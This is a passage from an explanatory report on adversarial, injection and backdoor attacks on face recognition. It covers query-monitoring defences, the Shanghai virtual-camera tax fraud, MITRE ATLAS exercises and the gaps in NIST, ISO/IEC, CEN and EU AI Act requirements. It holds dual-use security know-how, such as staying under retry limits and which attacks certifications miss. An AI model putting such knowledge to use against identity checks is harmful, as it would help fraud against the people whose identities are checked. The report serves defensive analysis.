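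Fixed test pairs help narrow down the cause of drift. If a known pair still produces the same score, the model and the comparison have probably not changed, and the drift probably comes from the incoming photographs. The operator can then compare cameras, sites and groups of users. There seem to be no published tests of drift monitoring as a way to detect attacks on face recognition, so its false alarm and miss rates are unknown.

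### Attacks with nothing to count

All these methods work only if the attacker makes repeated attempts on the system. But someone with a copy of the model, or with a surrogate whose attacks transfer to it, can run thousands of optimisation steps on their own computer and submit only the final photograph. Chen and colleagues point out that their approach cannot, by definition, detect an attack built without querying the system. They suggest combining it with a defence against transferred attacks, such as a form of adversarial training.

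Some stateful defences look for people who send queries to build a copy of the model. This gives little protection in face recognition because attackers can download good models for free. An attacker using a backdoor also needs only one attempt.

An insider can carry out an attack that needs many scores without making repeated attempts. A provider who has enrolled synthetic faces in a one-to-many system can collect the scores from the victim's own search, which would be counted like any other search.

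### What the operator has to keep

A monitor with memory has to store something about every query. Chen and colleagues store short vectors instead of images, partly because keeping users' images longer than necessary creates a privacy risk. For faces, a vector may not be much safer, because template inversion can reconstruct a face from a stolen embedding. A log of embeddings from a watch-list camera would also include passers-by who never enrolled, so it could expose more people than the template database does.

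The hashes in *Blacklight* are harder to turn back into faces. Li and colleagues estimate that the hashes for a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes, and they suggest clearing the store and changing the secret value every day or two. A store cleared that often would not cover all of an attack that a rate limit had spread over ten days.

Counts can cover a longer period because they don't require storing photographs or embeddings. A four-byte daily counter for each of 500,000 templates takes up 2 megabytes a day, or about 730 megabytes a year. These counters still record how often each person uses the system, which may itself be sensitive. A histogram of everybody's scores reveals almost nothing about any one person because it pools the scores, but pooling also hides an attack on one template.

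## What attacks are on record, and what monitoring do standards and laws require?

Operators rarely publish their logs, so outsiders learn about real attacks mainly from incident databases, news reports and companies that sell defences. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI systems. It lists both real incidents and exercises in which researchers attack a system to test it.

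### The Shanghai tax fraud

The best-documented crime is a fraud against the tax authority in Shanghai. According to AVID (2023), another database, two people began the scheme in 2018. They set up a shell company and used the tax system to send invoices to supposed clients. To get in, they had to pass a face check as somebody else. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that the group bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market. A copy of the ATLAS record, PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, says that the attackers then played a generated video through a virtual camera, an app that passes a video off as the camera's live signal, and the system accepted them as the victim.

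This was an injection attack using stolen photographs. None of these accounts mentions an optimised perturbation or a reconstruction from similarity scores, and the attackers had little need for either, because a good photograph of the victim would normally match. The main obstacle was the liveness check, which they passed with the video.

The databases' labels don't show this difference. MITRE (2023) calls the case an adversarial attack in a fact sheet, and AVID files it under "Adversarial Example", the usual term for an input optimised to mislead a model. A count of attacks on embeddings based on these labels would wrongly include this case. The size of the loss is also uncertain. MITRE reports losses of over $77 million, while the newspaper values the fake invoices at $76.2 million, which may differ from what the fraudsters earned or what the authority lost.

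### Exercises, tools and vendors' claims

The recorded case closest to an optimised attack is an exercise by MITRE's own team, described in PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*. The team attacked a commercial face identification service in the physical world, aiming to make it misidentify someone in a particular way. They combined ordinary hacking steps, such as finding valid accounts, with techniques specific to machine learning. The case shows that skilled testers can do this to a commercial product, but it is not evidence that criminals have done so.

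A second exercise used deepfakes, which are generated or face-swapped images and videos. According to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025), staff at iProov, a company that sells face verification, fed face-swapped video into a "know your customer" (KYC) check, which banks and similar businesses use to verify new customers' identities. The video passed the liveness check in a test environment.

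In a related case from October 2024, which ATLAS lists as an incident, security researchers found criminals selling ProKYC, a tool that makes fake identity documents and matching selfie videos. The record, as PromptRiskDB reproduces it, describes how a buyer could use the tool but identifies no specific fraud. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) also concentrates on face swapping in KYC checks.

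Vendors describe a fast-growing threat. Fintech News Singapore quotes iProov's chief scientific officer on "an explosion in attack vectors" over the previous 12 months. His company profits from concern about attacks, though he may be right. Vendors' attack counts also depend on the accuracy of their own detectors. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine checks would report 100,000 attacks in ten million checks even if there had been none.

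### How much does the lack of cases prove?

None of these records describes a criminal who optimised an image against a face recognition model. This is weak evidence that no one has done it, because ATLAS relies partly on submissions, and court or police files may contain cases that nobody submitted. A successful login with an optimised face would also look like any other fraudulent login, so investigators would have to recover the image or the attacker's software to learn how the attack worked.

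If a fraction *q* of such crimes became public with the method correctly identified, the chance that *n* independent crimes would leave no public record is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If *q* were 1%, a figure used only for illustration, a hundred crimes would have a 37% chance of leaving no record, and three hundred would have a 5% chance. The lack of recorded cases would then be evidence against many hundreds of crimes but not against a few dozen. For dodging, *q* is probably much lower, since missed matches rarely come to light.

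Criminals have easier methods, which is a better reason to think such crimes are rare. Someone with a photograph of the victim and a face-swapping app does not need to calculate gradients. Such crimes could become more common if liveness checks and deepfake detectors improve, or if someone packages an optimised attack as a tool like ProKYC.

### What NIST requires at login

NIST, the US government's standards agency, sets rules for online identity checks in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The volume on logging in requires face recognition to have a false match rate (FMR) of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group at a fixed threshold. This rate covers only zero-effort impostors, who present their own faces without trying to imitate the user. NIST gives this as one reason for allowing face recognition only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or a security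 key.

Face recognition systems must have presentation attack detection. In testing, the system should accept fewer than 7% of impostors' presentation attacks. To counter injection attacks, NIST recommends that the operator check the integrity of the camera and device, for example with signed data from the device. If a central server does the comparison, the operator must first authenticate the camera or device.

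The retry limits affect attacks that need repeated attempts. A system with presentation attack detection may allow ten failures in a row. It must then wait at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and switch off face recognition after 100 failures. Without such detection, the limits are five and 50. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 100 random strangers would match is about 1%.

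The attack by Kim and colleagues needed 100 scores, the same number as NIST's limit on consecutive failed attempts. At the minimum delay, an attacker could make that many attempts in about 45 minutes, and NIST's biometric rules do not forbid a system from returning scores. NIST also recommends resetting the counter after a successful login, so if the victim logged in every morning, an attacker could make 99 failed attempts a day without reaching the limit. Counting failures for each template over a longer period would detect this. The requirement for a physical authenticator is a stronger obstacle, because the attacker would also need the victim's device.

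NIST allows systems to update templates with images from logins, and requires a time limit on these updates. Lovisotto and colleagues proposed a check for templates that drift steadily towards another face, but NIST does not require such a check.

### What NIST requires at enrolment

NIST's volume on identity proofing, the process of establishing who a new customer is, makes the 7% limit on presentation attacks mandatory for remote checks. When a whole database is searched, at most one search in 1,000 may produce a false match. With a million people enrolled, that requires an FMR of roughly one in a billion for each comparison. This limit also concerns accidental matches.

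Providers must look for virtual cameras, device emulators and phones with disabled security controls. They must also analyse every submitted image and video for signs of modification or forgery, test the analysis software on genuine and manipulated media, and document how many manipulated items it misses.

This last rule comes closest to requiring a detector for adversarial photographs, because these are manipulated images. A provider could meet it with one of the pixel classifiers described earlier. But NIST asks only for tests against "available attack artifacts", and its discussion concerns deepfakes, so a provider that tested only face swaps would seem to comply. The volume does not require monitoring of embeddings or the model's internal values.

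Other rules cover some of the remaining attacks indirectly. Providers must use measures against automated attacks, such as bot detection and traffic analysis, which might detect the thousands of queries a hill-climbing attack makes. They must also apply NIST's general security controls, which would be the main protection against someone who changes a threshold or replaces a template.

NIST tests face recognition algorithms on ordinary photographs and separately evaluates software that detects presentation attacks, but neither programme certifies resistance to images optimised to fool an algorithm. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning covers evasion and poisoning. It defines terms and describes defences but sets no test that products must pass.

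### Standards for the camera and the channel behind it

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, covers only attacks at the camera. These include printed patches and patterned glasses, but a certificate is evidence of how a system handles such objects only if the laboratory used them in its tests.

In November 2024, the European standards body CEN published a technical specification on injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. It covers only attacks that replace the captured sample before the system extracts features from it. CEN approved the specification for three years and planned to ask its members after two whether to make it a full European standard. The Swedish edition, SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), has the same scope.

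An international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, is due in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). An early working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), describes in detail how such a test could work, though the final version may differ.

The draft requires an injected image to look natural to the attack detector, pass the quality checks and match the victim's template. It defines a modified sample as including any image that an attacker has altered to impersonate a victim or hide their own features, which covers both adversarial impersonation and dodging. However, its examples are replayed recordings, edited and morphed images, deepfakes and synthetic faces. For the "Substantial" level, the laboratory must try at least ten kinds of image and two injection methods within 25 working days.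 For "High", the minimum is 15 kinds and three methods. The laboratory chooses the attacks and does not have to include an optimised perturbation.

The laboratory rates each successful attack by the effort it takes, including time, expertise and equipment. A product fails if the laboratory can repeat a successful attack rated at or below the level of the test. Attacks with a higher rating do not count, so a product can pass at "Substantial" even though a "High" attack fooled it. An optimised attack that needs an expert and detailed knowledge of the product could well be rated too high to count. The developer can keep the report private.

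A pass therefore does not show what share of attacks the product misses, and it gives little assurance about false alarms. The draft requires at least 300 genuine transactions and recommends that the system reject at most 15% of them. Even if the system rejects none of the 300, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 1%, which is far too high where attacks are rare.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err ("adversarial examples" in the Act's wording) and attacks on confidentiality. This list covers most of the attacks on models in the earlier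 sections, including backdoors. The article sets no maximum miss rate and requires no particular monitor.

The duty also covers only some face recognition systems. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes remote biometric identification, such as comparing passers-by with a watch list, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be. A bank's selfie check and a phone's face unlock would normally be excluded, and the separate entry on border control exempts the verification of travel documents. The Act therefore imposes the duty where dodging is the main concern but largely leaves out the one-to-one checks that impersonators attack.

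The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The obligations for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the same new date in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

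### What a certificate leaves out

The table compares what the main documents cover.

| Document | Camera | Input channel | Model, scores and threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, login | Detection required | Device checks recommended, partly required for central comparison | Accidental error rates, a fixed threshold and retry limits |
| NIST, identity proofing | Detection required for remote checks | Device checks and image analysis required | Accidental error rates and general security controls |
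| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Yes | No | No separate test |
| CEN | No | Yes | No separate test |
| AI Act, Article 15 | General duty | General duty | Names adversarial examples and poisoning, but sets no test |

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, sets criteria for false accepts, false rejects and presentation attacks in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2024). Kantara, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection attack detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

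iProov (2025) advertises a FIDO certificate for presentation attacks together with a CEN/TS 18099 test at "Level 4 (High)". The numbering can confuse buyers, because "High" is Level 3 in the ISO/IEC draft, and the laboratory iBeta offers CEN tests up to Level 3. Between them, the two certificates cover the camera and the channel behind it.

They do not cover a backdoor in the model, an edited final layer, a lowered threshold or a service that reveals its scores. They also leave a gap at enrolment, because neither a presentation attack test nor an injection test of the live video would necessarily include the reference picture, where the dating app demonstrations put the false face.

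An adversarial photograph fed in through a virtual camera is within the scope of an injection test, but a pass is little evidence that the product resists such photographs unless the laboratory tried one. The result would also need to state which recognition model the product was using, because the perturbation has to work on a particular model.
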